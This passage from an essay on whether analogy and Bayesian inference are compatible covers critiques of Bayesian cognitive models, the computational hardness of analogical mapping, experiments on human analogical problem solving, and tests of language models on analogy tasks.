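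This fits the examples of ships, mice and the moon very well, but not the comparison between atoms and vibrating strings, where physicists had no common fact to rely on and were using the analogy to look for one. Bartha accepts that local facts provide most of the justification but thinks general templates are still useful, because they show where a common fact is needed and whether anyone has established it.

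Norton's view is compatible with using Bayes' rule. A Bayesian network can represent Galileo's argument once someone knows enough about light to draw the arrows. But if Norton is right, no single prior will pick out the good analogies in every subject. The claim that analogy and Bayesian inference share a task would then have to be tested one subject at a time.

Votsis is more hopeful about a universal model, though he agrees that existing ones fail. Hesse's is too strict, and Mill's is too generous because it counts any similarity that isn't known to be irrelevant. Every year, several people in Korea are poisoned because they mistake the marsh marigold for an edible plant that looks very similar, and Mill's rule would encourage that mistake. Bartha's model accepts correlations as well as causes, but Votsis objects that it can't separate the correlations worth trusting from the rest.

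His remedy is to require that the concepts in the argument be uniform in the relevant respect. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things we call by one name, such as games, may have only overlapping resemblances, with no feature common to all. Votsis replies that some scientific concepts are much more uniform than this, and that research tends to make them more so. The requirement is sensible, since an inference from one sample of copper to another is safer than an inference from one game to another. But we have to investigate copper or games to find out whether the concept is uniform enough, so the universal model would still depend on the local facts that Norton emphasises.

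## Objections to describing thought as Bayesian inference

If Norton is right that no single prior picks out the good analogies in every subject, someone has to choose a prior for each subject. Critics of Bayesian theories of thought say that the freedom to choose priors lets modellers fit almost any behaviour. They also object that the calculations would take a brain far too long, and that Bayes' rule can be used to weigh hypotheses but doesn't explain where they come from. All three objections apply to Safron's argument, because he describes analogy in Bayesian terms.

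### A prior for slow speeds

Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. In 2002 Yair Weiss and colleagues proposed a Bayesian explanation. If people expect most things to move slowly, their estimate of an object's speed will fall between that prior expectation and what they see. Fog makes the visual evidence less precise, so the prior has more influence and objects seem slower.

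For example, suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 9, and the visual evidence points to a speed of 10. The best estimate is 9 on a clear day, when the evidence has a variance of 1, and 5 in fog, when it has a variance of 9.

Bowers and Davis point out in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that Weiss and colleagues admitted they had no direct evidence for this prior. Later experiments found that fast-moving objects often seem even faster at low contrast. Two Bayesian modellers answered that their theory could fit this result too, with a prior that rises again at high speeds. In the example, moving the centre of the prior from 0 to 20 changes the estimates to 11 on a clear day and 15 in fog. Bayes' rule can therefore fit both the illusion and its opposite. Neither result supports the theory much if the only reason for the prior is the result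 itself.

Modellers can also adjust what they assume people want. Goalkeepers stop more penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they nearly always jump early. One group of researchers argued that jumping is optimal because goalkeepers feel worse about letting in a goal if they stood still. Bowers and Davis object that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too.

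Taking the prior from real data doesn't fully solve the problem. In a study by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, people heard that a film had earned $10 million so far and predicted its final total. A Bayesian model with a prior based on the earnings of actual films fitted their answers well. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, questioned the model's likelihood, which assumed that people were equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings. Big films make most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so nobody heard about it when it had earned only $10 million. With a more realistic likelihood, the model would predict lower totals than people did.

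Marcus and Davis also worry about which tasks researchers choose. In one experiment, people judged whether towers of blocks would fall, and a model that combined Newton's physics with slightly blurred vision predicted their answers closely. When Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, it predicted that people would almost never make a mistake. But children and many adults often get these problems wrong, for instance by counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot.

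In 2011, the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a broader objection to "Bayesian fundamentalism", which explains behaviour in terms of the problem the environment poses and leaves out how the mind represents and processes information. Such a theory could hardly conflict with structure mapping, because it does not cover the processes that structure mapping describes.

### What Bayesian modellers reply

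Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had confused models with frameworks. An experiment can refute a particular Bayesian model but not the Bayesian framework, and the same is true of other frameworks, such as neural networks and evolution by natural selection. Scientists judge a framework by whether it keeps producing models that make successful new predictions.

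Defenders of Bayesian models deny that these models are unusually flexible. They argue that someone who builds a neural network also chooses its architecture, training data and learning rule, and that these choices are just less visible than a prior. For example, neural-network models of reading often make a word's effect depend on the logarithm of its frequency, mainly because this fits the data. Dennis Norris's Bayesian model of reading explains the pattern by using a word's frequency as its prior. But Norris also allowed other factors into the prior, such as the age at which people learn a word, and Bowers and Davis think this makes the model much harder to refute.

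Responding to Jones and Love's complaint, Griffiths and colleagues doubt that Bayesian fundamentalists exist. They compare a Bayesian model to the theory of aerodynamics, which explains what a bird's wing has to achieve but not how its muscles work. In their view, the brain might use a procedure that looks nothing like Bayes' rule. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, took this to mean that few researchers, if any, think the mind performs or approximates Bayesian computations. Some published claims had sounded stronger. Griffiths and Tenenbaum, for instance, had concluded that everyday judgments follow the same "optimal statistical principles" as perception and memory. Frank (2013), responding to another critic of Bayesian models, wrote that many researchers' attitudes to such claims had changed as more work examined mental processes.

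This is a good answer to the charge that Bayesian models are uniquely flexible, but it doesn't help Safron much. If a Bayesian model describes only what a good solution looks like, its success with analogies can be evidence that analogy and Bayesian inference solve the same task, but not that they use the same mechanism. And if no experiment can refute the Bayesian framework, its compatibility with analogy is no more surprising than the fact that any match score can be converted into a probability.

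Models of analogy differ a lot in how flexible they are. Battleday and Griffiths fitted people's judgments by giving new theories a weight of 600, which they chose after seeing the results. Holyoak and colleagues' causal model had no free parameters and still got the order of the trovid judgments right, so the objection about flexibility has much less force against it.

### Getting the numbers wrong and the structure right

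A different kind of evidence against Bayesian theories is that people often handle probabilities badly. Bowers and Davis give the example of a cancer that affects 0.5% of a population. A test detects 99.5% of cases and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. The probability that someone who tests positive has the cancer is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.995}{(0.005 \times 0.995) + (0.995 \times 0.01)} \approx 0.33$$

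In a well-known study of a similar problem, 95 out of 100 doctors gave an answer close to the test's detection rate, as if the rarity of the disease didn't matter.

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (April 2026) offers a strong defence of the Bayesian view. It distinguishes calculating a probability within a known causal structure from working out the structure, and argues that people are better at working out the structure than the doctors' answers suggest. For example, people who learn of one plausible cause of an effect become less confident in the other possible causes, as Bayes' rule requires. People also ignored the rarity of the disease less often when told that harmless cysts caused the false alarms.

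This defence suits analogy well, since an analogy mainly carries over structure, but it gives up some of what is distinctively Bayesian. If people are good at structure and poor at numbers, it becomes more plausible that they carry over rankings of causes, as Myers and Gentner suggest, which doesn't require probabilities. The strongest recent challenge comes from Xue and Rahnev, whose proposed experiment would leave modellers little room for adjustment. Early evidence on confidence in perception already counts against explicit use of Bayes' rule.

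### How hard it is to find the best mapping

Suppose two situations each contain *n* objects, and every object must have a partner. The first object has *n* possible partners, the second has *n* − 1, and so on, so there are *n*! one-to-one mappings. Allowing objects to go unmatched, as structure mapping does, gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}^2 k!$$

where *k* is the number of objects that have a partner.

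| Objects in each situation | Mappings that match every object | Mappings that can leave objects out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 720 | 13,327 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 234,662,231 |
| 15 | about 1.3 trillion | about 307 trillion |
| 18 | about 6.4 quadrillion | about 3 quintillion |

Checking every complete mapping at a million per second would take less than 4 seconds for 10 objects and about 15 days for 15 objects. The last number in the table is larger than the number of seconds since the universe began.

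A problem can have many candidates and still be easy. A pack of cards has far more possible orders than any number in the table, but anyone can sort one in a few minutes without trying them all. To argue that a problem has no such shortcut, computer scientists usually prove that it is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also provide fast methods for a large family of other problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find, including many in scheduling and route planning. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers assume that none exists, though this is unproved.

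Finding the best mapping under structure-mapping theory is NP-hard. In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues investigated which restrictions on the two descriptions would make it manageable. Restricting the nesting is not enough, and neither is limiting the number of items in each relation. SME's designers had suspected that flat descriptions, with little nesting, made the problem hard, while others had hoped that people cope by keeping relations small.

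Analogies are easier to find when there are few objects to match. Once a program has decided which objects correspond, it can quickly build the rest of the mapping up from them. This explains why the atom and the solar system were easier for SME to match than a composer and a general, even though the descriptions were similar in size. The first pair has two objects on each side, which can be matched in at most 7 ways, while the second has six on each side, which can be matched in at most 13,327.

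Wareham, Evans and van Rooij (2011), in *What Does (and Doesn't) Make Analogical Problem Solving Easy?*, proved that two related tasks, finding the stored situation with the best relational match and finding the inferences most relevant to a goal, are also intractable in general. Gentner's group had suggested that experts manage the first task because they store small, abstract schemas. Wareham and colleagues show that small schemas alone don't guarantee a fast search, even if memory contains only two of them. Another condition must also hold, such as each relation appearing only a few times in the same description.

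### Why approximation isn't enough

Bayesian inference can be computationally intractable. Suppose a doctor wants to find the most probable combination of diseases given a patient's symptoms. If the patient may or may not have each of 25 diseases, there are 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, possible combinations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij point out in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this kind of problem is NP-hard when there are no restrictions on how the probabilities can depend on one another.

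Griffiths and colleagues accept that people can't be computing exact solutions to most realistic problems. They expect the mind to use approximations, like the stored examples in Shi and colleagues' account. But for the doctor's problem, finding a combination whose probability is close to the maximum is also NP-hard. So is finding one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, for any threshold between 0 and 1. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, adds that estimating probabilities by random sampling is also intractable in general. Safron's appeal to predictive coding doesn't avoid this problem, because the predictions in an unrestricted network are probabilities of this kind.

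Programs that approximate Bayesian inference often run quickly and give good answers, but Kwisthout and colleagues explain that they do so only for some kinds of problem, so a theory of the mind has to specify which kinds people face. One restriction that works is to require low treewidth, which means that the network is close to a simple branching tree. If the treewidth is 3 and each variable has two values, the work for 35 variables is roughly proportional to 2³ × 35 = 280, compared with 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, for checking every combination. A doctor could use this shortcut if each disease interacted with only a few others. Tree-like structure can also make analogies easier. *Practical Optimal-Solution Algorithms for Schema-based Analogy Mapping* includes a proof that one version of the mapping problem is fast to solve for some tree-shaped descriptions but NP-hard for collections of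 separate trees.

Levy (2023) raises a philosophical objection in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, arguing that, given a reasonable understanding of approximation, it is a mistake to view the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality. The hardness results suggest one reason to be careful with the word "approximation". If a procedure's answers can be arbitrarily far from the Bayesian answer on many problems, anyone who calls it an approximation needs to explain where it comes close.

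These results mean that translating one theory into the other can't explain how people think so quickly. They don't refute structure mapping or Bayesian inference, since both may work well on the problems people actually meet. The restrictions might even favour a Bayesian account of analogy in small cases. With five objects in each situation, there are only 1,546 ways to match them, so a program could average over all the mappings if it could quickly calculate the probability of each.

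Wareham and colleagues suggest testing such explanations by varying the restricted quantities and checking whether people slow down or make more mistakes. If people rely on having few objects, adding objects should hurt their performance more than adding layers of nesting.

### Where hypotheses come from

Bayes' rule moves probability between hypotheses that a learner already has. Someone whose only hypotheses are that heat is a property of certain materials or that cold flows out of ice could collect evidence for years without thinking that a temperature difference drives a flow of heat. Comparing heat with water could produce that idea in a few seconds. This is a large part of why people value analogy and why Gentner thinks it comes before Bayesian inference.

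Bayesians can reply that a hypothesis can have a prior before the learner has thought of it. In Kemp and Jern's model, every sentence in the logical language has a prior from the start, so a new hypothesis is just one the learner hasn't yet evaluated. Nonparametric models such as the Infinite Relational Model would even let a child playing with metal objects discover a fourth class that no earlier object belonged to. In hierarchical models, experience of many situations affects which hypotheses have high priors in the next one.

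These models greatly enlarge the set of possible hypotheses, but the set is still limited. The Infinite Relational Model can find a new pattern of interactions, but it can't form the idea that one object prevents two others from interacting. A hierarchical model that learns which structures are common still needs a set of possible structures.

Analogy may be no better than a Bayesian model at inventing concepts from nothing. PHINEAS relied on a vocabulary that people had designed for it, and when SME infers that something like caloric must exist, the role of that substance comes from the source domain. Analogy's clearest advantage is in search, where it can help a learner decide which rules to try first. Even Kemp and Jern's simple cards allow about a million rules.

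### Analogy as a source of proposals

Statisticians often search large sets of hypotheses by sampling. In one standard method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the learner holds one hypothesis *h* at a time and a proposal step suggests another, *h*′. The learner moves to *h*′ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)} \times \frac{Q(h \mid h')}{Q(h' \mid h)}\right)$$

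where *Q*(*h*′ | *h*) is the probability of proposing *h*′ from *h*. The learner never has to add up the probabilities of all the hypotheses, and after enough steps spends time on each in proportion to its posterior.

Analogy could provide the proposals. Suppose a learner thinks that warming an object leaves its weight unchanged, and the water analogy suggests that warming makes it heavier. After a rough weighing, the likelihood times the prior is 0.06 for the current hypothesis and 0.02 for the new one. If proposals in the two directions were equally likely, the learner would accept the new hypothesis, once proposed, with probability 1/3. If the analogy makes this proposal four times as likely as the reverse one, that probability falls to 1/12. In both cases, the learner spends three times as long on the correct hypothesis as on the new one in the long run. The analogy affects which hypotheses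 the learner tries and how soon, but not how confident the learner eventually is in each.

This division of labour also makes the hardness of structure mapping less of a problem, because a proposal doesn't have to come from the best possible mapping. Wareham and colleagues note that a program can quickly find a mapping to which nothing more can be added, even though finding the best one is NP-hard. They also show that the best mapping doesn't always carry over the inferences most relevant to a goal, so trying several quick mappings might be better than insisting on the best. The resulting inferences still have to be checked against the target, and Bayes' rule would do that here. But even with good proposals, sampling remains intractable for some problems.

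If thinking works like this, analogy and Bayesian inference do different parts of a larger task, and describing one as the other would hide that difference. The learner could replace analogy with random changes to the current hypothesis and would eventually reach the same beliefs, though perhaps much more slowly. Or the learner could keep the analogies and judge them without Bayesian inference, as PHINEAS does by simulating its new theories. Their complementary roles make analogy and Bayesian inference compatible, but this isn't any of the three kinds of compatibility that Safron asserts.

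Researchers could test this account by reminding two groups of different sources and then giving both the same evidence about a new topic. If analogy only supplies proposals, the groups should disagree at first and then converge as they think longer. If the disagreement persisted, the analogies would probably be affecting people's priors as well.

There is some reason to think that analogy affects how people weigh hypotheses they already have, as well as suggesting new ones. In Rogers and Landy's experiment, a result about rats changed people's confidence in a claim they had already considered about humans.

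## Evidence on whether intelligence rests on analogy

Whether analogy suggests hypotheses, helps people weigh them or does both, it could still be one useful ability among many. The claim that intelligence rests on analogy can mean at least four things, and each needs a different kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People use analogy widely | Observations of how people solve problems, explain and argue |
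| Skill at analogy goes with intelligence | Correlations between test scores |
| Other abilities need analogy | Cases in which an ability fails because analogy is missing |
| Other abilities consist of analogy | Signs that a single process carries out both |

Hofstadter's strong thesis is that thinking consists of analogy. Most of the evidence concerns three weaker claims, namely that people use analogy constantly, that people who are good at analogy tend to be good at thinking, and that thinking requires analogy. These could all be true even if the strong thesis were false. Similarly, lawyers read all day, good readers tend to do well at law, and nobody could practise modern law without reading, but a legal argument doesn't consist of reading.

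### Solving a problem with a story

The psychologist Karl Duncker gave 42 people the problem of the doctor whose rays would destroy healthy tissue along with a tumour. Only two thought of aiming weak rays at the tumour from several directions, and both needed prompting. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested whether the story of the general and the fortress would help people solve the problem. In their first experiment, all ten students who read the story and were told to use it as a hint suggested converging rays, compared with none of the ten who read no story.

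A story could also mislead people. In another version, the general digs a tunnel under the mined roads. Eight of the ten students who read it suggested operating or inserting a tube, compared with five of the ten who read no story, though the problem said that operating was impossible. Even a helpful story left people with fewer other ideas. In the next experiment, students who had read about the converging soldiers averaged 1.2 other ideas, while those who had read no story averaged 2.1.

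These students knew that the story was relevant. To test people who didn't know this, Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorise three stories for what seemed to be a memory test, with the general's story in the middle. The students then tried the doctor's problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who received no hint, three solved it, but two of these gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories. The two groups remembered the general's story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements.

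In a final experiment, students memorised the general's story on its own. The table shows how many people found the converging rays in each of the last three set-ups (a dash means that there was no such group):

| How people met the story | No relevant story | Story, no hint | Story and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| On paper, free to reread it | 8% | – | 76% |
| Memorised with two other stories | – | 20% | 92% |
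| Memorised alone | 10% | 41% | 76% |

More people noticed the analogy when no other stories competed with it, though the difference could have been due to chance. Pedone and colleagues (2001) give similar figures as typical of this research. About 10% of people solve the problem without a story, about 30% after reading one, and roughly another 50% after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, replicated the effect of the hint and compared using an analogy to remembering to carry out an intention, such as posting a letter, which people can forget to do even when they know it needs doing.

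People transfer solutions better when the two problems look alike. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics and computer programming often use earlier examples as guides, but that people rarely transfer a solution unprompted between fields that differ on the surface. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, review later research showing that surface similarity affects which cases people retrieve, even though they prefer relational similarity when they judge an analogy. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, set out to separate these two effects, and the MAC/FAC model reproduces both.

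### What failing to notice implies

The students who received no hint had a good source in memory, and the other group's results show that students like them could map it onto the problem. But most of them never thought of it. If thinking consisted of finding relational matches in memory, they should have found this one. The experiments therefore show that people can use distant analogies, but count against the idea that they do so constantly.

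Hofstadter could answer that the students were using other analogies. In Duncker's study, 29% of people suggested sending the rays down an open passage such as the oesophagus, and perhaps they were thinking of how food reaches the stomach. The experiments measure only whether people used one particular analogy, so they neither rule this out nor provide evidence for it. But the theory is hard to test if its defenders can assume an unseen analogy whenever people miss the obvious one.

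A better answer is that most analogies are too ordinary to attract attention. A student reading the tumour problem instantly recognises a doctor, a patient and a tumour, and on Hofstadter's view each recognition is an analogy. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1995) similarly describes most remindings as mundane, "as when a bicycle reminds one of another bicycle". If Gentner and Markman are right that people compare two bicycles by the same process they use to compare an atom with a solar system, they might use that process all day and still fail to connect the general's story to the tumour problem.

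This answer protects the thesis but changes what counts as evidence for it. As with the two mangoes, matching features alone could explain why seeing one bicycle reminds someone of another. To show that recognition involves aligning relations, researchers would need to test cases where features suggest one category and relations suggest another, and find that people categorize by relations even when they respond quickly and are not asked to compare anything.

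### Analogies in intelligence tests

The evidence that skill at analogy correlates with intelligence is much stronger. Holyoak told The MIT Press Reader that the educational psychologist Richard Snow and his team analysed people's performance on a wide range of ability tests. People who did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and some of the strongest correlations involved analogies. Verbal, mathematical and spatial analogy tests also correlated strongly with one another. Holyoak concludes that analogy tests are excellent measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about novel situations.

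However, a test can be an excellent measure of intelligence without testing what intelligence rests on. Suppose some general factor, such as how much information a person can keep in mind, correlates at 0.8 with scores on analogies and at 0.7 with scores on arithmetic. If nothing else connects the two tests, their scores will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, even though neither skill relies on the other.

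Analogy could also be central to intelligence tests because it depends on many other abilities, rather than because they depend on it. To solve "blindness is to sight as poverty is to wealth", a person has to know the words, find a relation between the first two, remember it and check it against the other two. A test that draws on so many abilities will correlate with tests of each of them.

Training studies could help separate these explanations. If practice at analogies made people better at tasks that don't look like analogies, but practice at those tasks didn't make them better at analogies, that would be some reason to think analogy is the more basic ability.

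### Animals and young children

In 2008 Derek Penn, Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that the human mind differs from those of other apes in kind, not just in degree. They attributed the difference to reasoning about the roles things play in relations, which Hummel and Heaton (2025) call role-based relational reasoning in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*. For example, someone who learns that *x* is larger than *y*, and that *y* is larger than *z*, can infer that *x* is larger than *z* without knowing what any of them are, because the inference depends only on their roles.

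Many researchers who study animals disagree. For example, the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued in 1997 that the difference is one of degree. Bumblebees can respond to relations between objects, and rats can infer causes in ways that go beyond simple association. Some chimpanzees can even match relations. When shown a pair of matching shapes, they choose another pair of matching shapes over a pair that differ, even though neither pair shares a shape with the original.

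Matching one pair of identical items to another looks like a small analogy, but an animal could also pass this test by noticing how much variety each pair contains, without representing the relation "same". The chimpanzees that succeeded had also learned to use symbols. Having a label for a relation may make it easier to match, which would mean that something like language comes before analogy. Hummel and Heaton think it remains unclear which animal feats require fully symbolic thought.

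Penn and colleagues' argument is awkward to cite in favour of Hofstadter, because if only humans draw analogies, then a cat judging a jump, a crow making a tool and a rat working out what causes what all do so without analogy. People share many of these abilities with other animals and probably carry them out in similar ways, so the more completely other animals lack analogy, the more of human thinking works without it. The comparative evidence could still show that science and mathematics need analogy, which would be an important result.

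Research on children has a similar implication. Holyoak and his students told children about a genie who moves his jewels from one bottle to another by rolling his magic carpet into a tube. The children then had to move balls to a bowl that was out of reach, using objects that included scissors, string, tape and a large sheet of paper. One four-year-old rolled up the paper without a hint. Children aged 10 to 12 almost always found the solution, at least after a hint, much as adults do with the doctor's problem.

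Holyoak thinks analogical thinking begins at age three. By then, most children can already talk, recognise hundreds of things and predict the effects of simple actions. If he is right about the timing, none of these abilities needs analogy to get started. But a two-year-old who fails a test of analogy may have forgotten the story or had trouble handling the paper used in the task. The tests can show that children draw analogies by a certain age, but they may miss simpler analogies that children draw earlier.

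### Removing relations and mapping from a model

Researchers can remove analogy from a model and see what else fails, which is hard to do with a person. Hummel and Heaton started with LISA, a simulated neural network that Hummel and Holyoak built to reason by analogy. LISA uses timing to keep track of who plays which role. When it represents a lion as larger than a monkey, its units for "larger" fire together with those for the lion, and its units for "smaller" fire together with those for the monkey. Swapping which units fire together reverses the relation. Hummel and Heaton call this dynamic binding and think even fruit flies can do it.

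All four versions of the model in their study kept this ability. Hummel and Heaton then removed one, both or neither of two others. The first was the ability to combine roles into a relation with more than one place, such as "*x* is smaller than *y*". The other was structure mapping, which here means learning which items correspond and using those correspondences later. They tested each version on four tasks:

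| Task | Neither ability | Relations only | Mapping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer a use for one object from its own properties | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Infer that a small toy will sit on a larger box | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Pick a stick for catching termites, despite a misleading colour | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Work out where the water goes in an unfamiliar coffee maker | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

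The termite task shows what mapping contributes. The model stores one stick that caught termites and one that didn't. A new stick has the length and width of the good one but the colour of the bad one. A version with mapping matches the new stick to the good one by shape and stores the match. Because each item can have only one partner, the model then tends not to match the new stick to the bad one by colour, and infers that the new stick will catch termites. A version without mapping evaluates each property without using earlier matches, and the colour leads to the wrong inference.

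In a seventeenth simulation, the version with neither ability had a stored memory of the relation "smaller than" but still couldn't perceive that relation, and it failed to place the toy. From this, Hummel and Heaton predict that people with Balint's syndrome, who can't see more than one object at a time because of brain damage, won't be able to judge whether one unfamiliar object will stack on another.

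Hummel and Heaton conclude that symbolic thought requires, at a minimum, both relations and structure mapping. They suggest that it may have taken so long to evolve because the same organism had to acquire both abilities. If the history of multicellular life lasted a day, symbolic thought would have appeared within the last 43 seconds.

This is the most direct argument that other abilities need something like analogy. Hummel and Heaton designed each task so that surface features would point to the wrong answer unless the model had the abilities in question. The results therefore show that neither ability can replace the other in LISA, but a different kind of system might solve the tasks another way. Hummel and Heaton note that transformers, the networks behind current language models, do impressive things without obviously having either ability.

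The simulations also don't show that analogy in particular is the foundation of intelligence. In them, relations matter as much as mapping, and both depend on binding. The termite task involves mapping but no relations between objects, so it isn't an analogy in the strict sense. Hummel and Heaton also switched off LISA's ability to copy whole statements from source to target, so none of the versions could produce a full candidate inference like the one about heat.

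### Other candidates for the foundation

Perception and action have a strong claim to be at least as basic as analogy. A cat that enters a strange room knows at once which surfaces it can walk on and which spaces it can hide in. According to Hummel and Heaton, it only needs to attach a property, such as "can be walked on", to each surface. Reaching for a glass may not require an explicit relation either. The distance between hand and glass involves two things, but because one of them is always the hand, the brain can treat "close to my hand" as a property of the glass. It can't do this when judging whether one suitcase will fit inside another, because neither suitcase is a fixed point of reference.

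Causal learning may also not rest entirely on analogy. Analogies can spread causal knowledge from one subject to another, as when a learner who knows that a pressure difference makes water flow concludes that a temperature difference makes heat flow. But someone first had to learn the fact about water. That knowledge may have come from an earlier analogy, but unless the chain of analogies goes back forever, some causal knowledge must come from another source. The rats' success suggests that animals can acquire it by watching and acting. One of the Early Systems that Holyoak attributes to infants also handles cause and effect.

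Language might come before analogy or develop alongside it. Words such as "cause" and "opposite" let people store a relation apart from the things it connects, which could explain why symbol training seemed to help the chimpanzees. If Holyoak is right that language and analogy are separate capacities, some brain injuries should damage one and largely spare the other. That would be difficult to explain if language consisted of analogy.

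Rule-following and deduction look like the clearest exceptions to the view that all thinking is analogy. The inference about *x*, *y* and *z* mentions only one situation, so there seems to be nothing to compare it with. Hummel and Heaton disagree. They point out that a student using *f* = *ma* has to work out which parts of a problem correspond to force, mass and acceleration. They suggest that the constraints on analogical mapping also apply in logic, language and explanation.

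Applying a rule does involve a set of correspondences, as when a student matches the quantities in a physics problem to the terms of an equation. But calling this analogy uses the word in a wider sense, because the equation isn't a second situation from which the student is reasoning. A spreadsheet also puts each number in its proper place in a formula. The hard part of the physics problem is deciding that a falling piano counts as a mass under a force, and experience of similar problems probably helps with that. So people may often use analogy to find the right rule and a different process to draw the conclusion.

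### Hinton's analogy machines

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has called people "analogy machines". In a conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, which The Singju Post transcribed, he said that brains are very good at perception and "quite good at reasoning by analogy", but not much good at reasoning, which he thinks people can't really do until they are teenagers.

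In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2023 WNYC Studios interview, Hinton applied the idea to writing. A word comes to mind halfway through a sentence, and the writer does not know why it fits. He attributes this to large patterns of neural activity that are "in effect, implementing analogies with lots of different stuff you know". Choosing the next word can therefore draw on almost everything a person has learned.

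Hinton gives his most detailed example in Yascha Mounk's interview, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. Someone has to choose between two absurd statements: either all dogs are male and all cats are female, or the reverse. Hinton says most men in his culture immediately find the first more natural, and that logic can't explain why. He thinks the brain represents each concept as a large set of active features, and that for these men the features of "cat" overlap more with those of "woman" than with those of "man".

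The example has the form of a four-term analogy, in which dog is to cat as male is to female. But Hinton explains it by comparing the things themselves, not the relations between them. This is the kind of similarity that lets us use what we know about one mango to judge the next. He also groups analogy with intuition and perception, which he thinks many animals are capable of and AI researchers should have studied first. Holyoak, by contrast, thinks that only humans have a general ability to reason by analogy. They disagree so sharply partly because they use "analogy" to mean different things.

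Hinton argues for analogy on the grounds that AI based on logic made slow progress, while neural networks eventually succeeded. This is good evidence that a system can become intelligent without starting from explicit rules, but weaker evidence for analogy, because a network can learn a great deal that has nothing to do with comparing situations. In Hinton's own account of how a network recognises birds, for example, some units detect edges, others combine edges into possible beaks and eyes, and others respond when a beak and an eye are in the right positions to form a head. That last step detects a relation, but the network has learned a fixed detector for it and doesn't need to map the bird onto another bird.

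### Analogies in language models

Language models are useful evidence because their designers gave them no special mechanism for analogy. They learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on verbal analogies, letter strings like Copycat's and grids of digits with a missing entry. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 matched or exceeded typical human performance on most of these tasks, and that its successor GPT-4 did well at analogies between stories.

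Holyoak (2025) adds in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?* that his group wrote new problems so that the models couldn't repeat answers from their training text. The models' scores ranged from somewhat below the average for college students to somewhat above it. The problems that people found hard were also hard for the models.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, who had developed Copycat with Hofstadter, suspected that the models were relying on familiar material, so they altered the letter problems by shuffling the alphabet. If the alphabet begins *a*, *c*, *b*, for example, the letter after *c* is *b*. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2025 that the altered problems also tested whether a model could count along an unfamiliar sequence, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it could write and run code. The dispute was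 therefore partly about whether the models had failed at analogy or at another skill the test required.

Musker and colleagues avoided the alphabet by mapping words to symbols. In one of their problems, "square" goes with *C C C*, "rectangle" with *c c c* and "circle" with *C C*. The solver should answer that "oval" goes with *c c*, because an oval is to a circle roughly as a rectangle is to a square. In a harder version, a glove goes with *X # X*, the torso with *V*, a shirt with *V # V* and the head with *M*. A hat should then go with *M # M*. Someone who ignored the words and looked only for patterns in the symbols would be right about a quarter of the time.

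In another set of problems, the answers depended on the properties of each thing. For example, a horse and a cat each get four asterisks, an ant gets six exclamation marks, and a chicken gets two. The number of symbols is the number of legs, and asterisks mean mammals, so a human gets two asterisks. To solve this, a person or a model has to work out which of the many facts about a horse matter. Hofstadter accused other researchers of doing this step by hand.

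In the second study, the best model matched people in every condition and beat them on the problems that combined several properties. In the first study, the best models reached human level in several conditions, but reordering the examples or adding an irrelevant line such as "pillow" affected them more than it affected people. Musker and colleagues conclude that language models show how analogy *could* arise from general learning, but probably not how it arises in people.

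*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explicit structure mapping can help a language model. It used stories, which are closer to the example of the general and the doctor than strings of symbols are. In one story, Johnny has too many projects, keeps working hard and gets a raise. The task is to decide which of several other stories has the same structure.

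YARN, a system that compares stories, first has a language model divide each story into events. The model then describes each event more abstractly, so "Johnny had too many projects" becomes a workload, a struggle and the main event of the story. A separate program matches the events of two stories one-to-one and scores the result. It can match Johnny's workload to the end of a relationship in another story, for example. The abstract descriptions consistently improved the matching, and the full system did as well as or better than language models that judged the stories directly. The remaining errors mostly came from choosing the wrong level of abstraction or missing causes that a story only implied.

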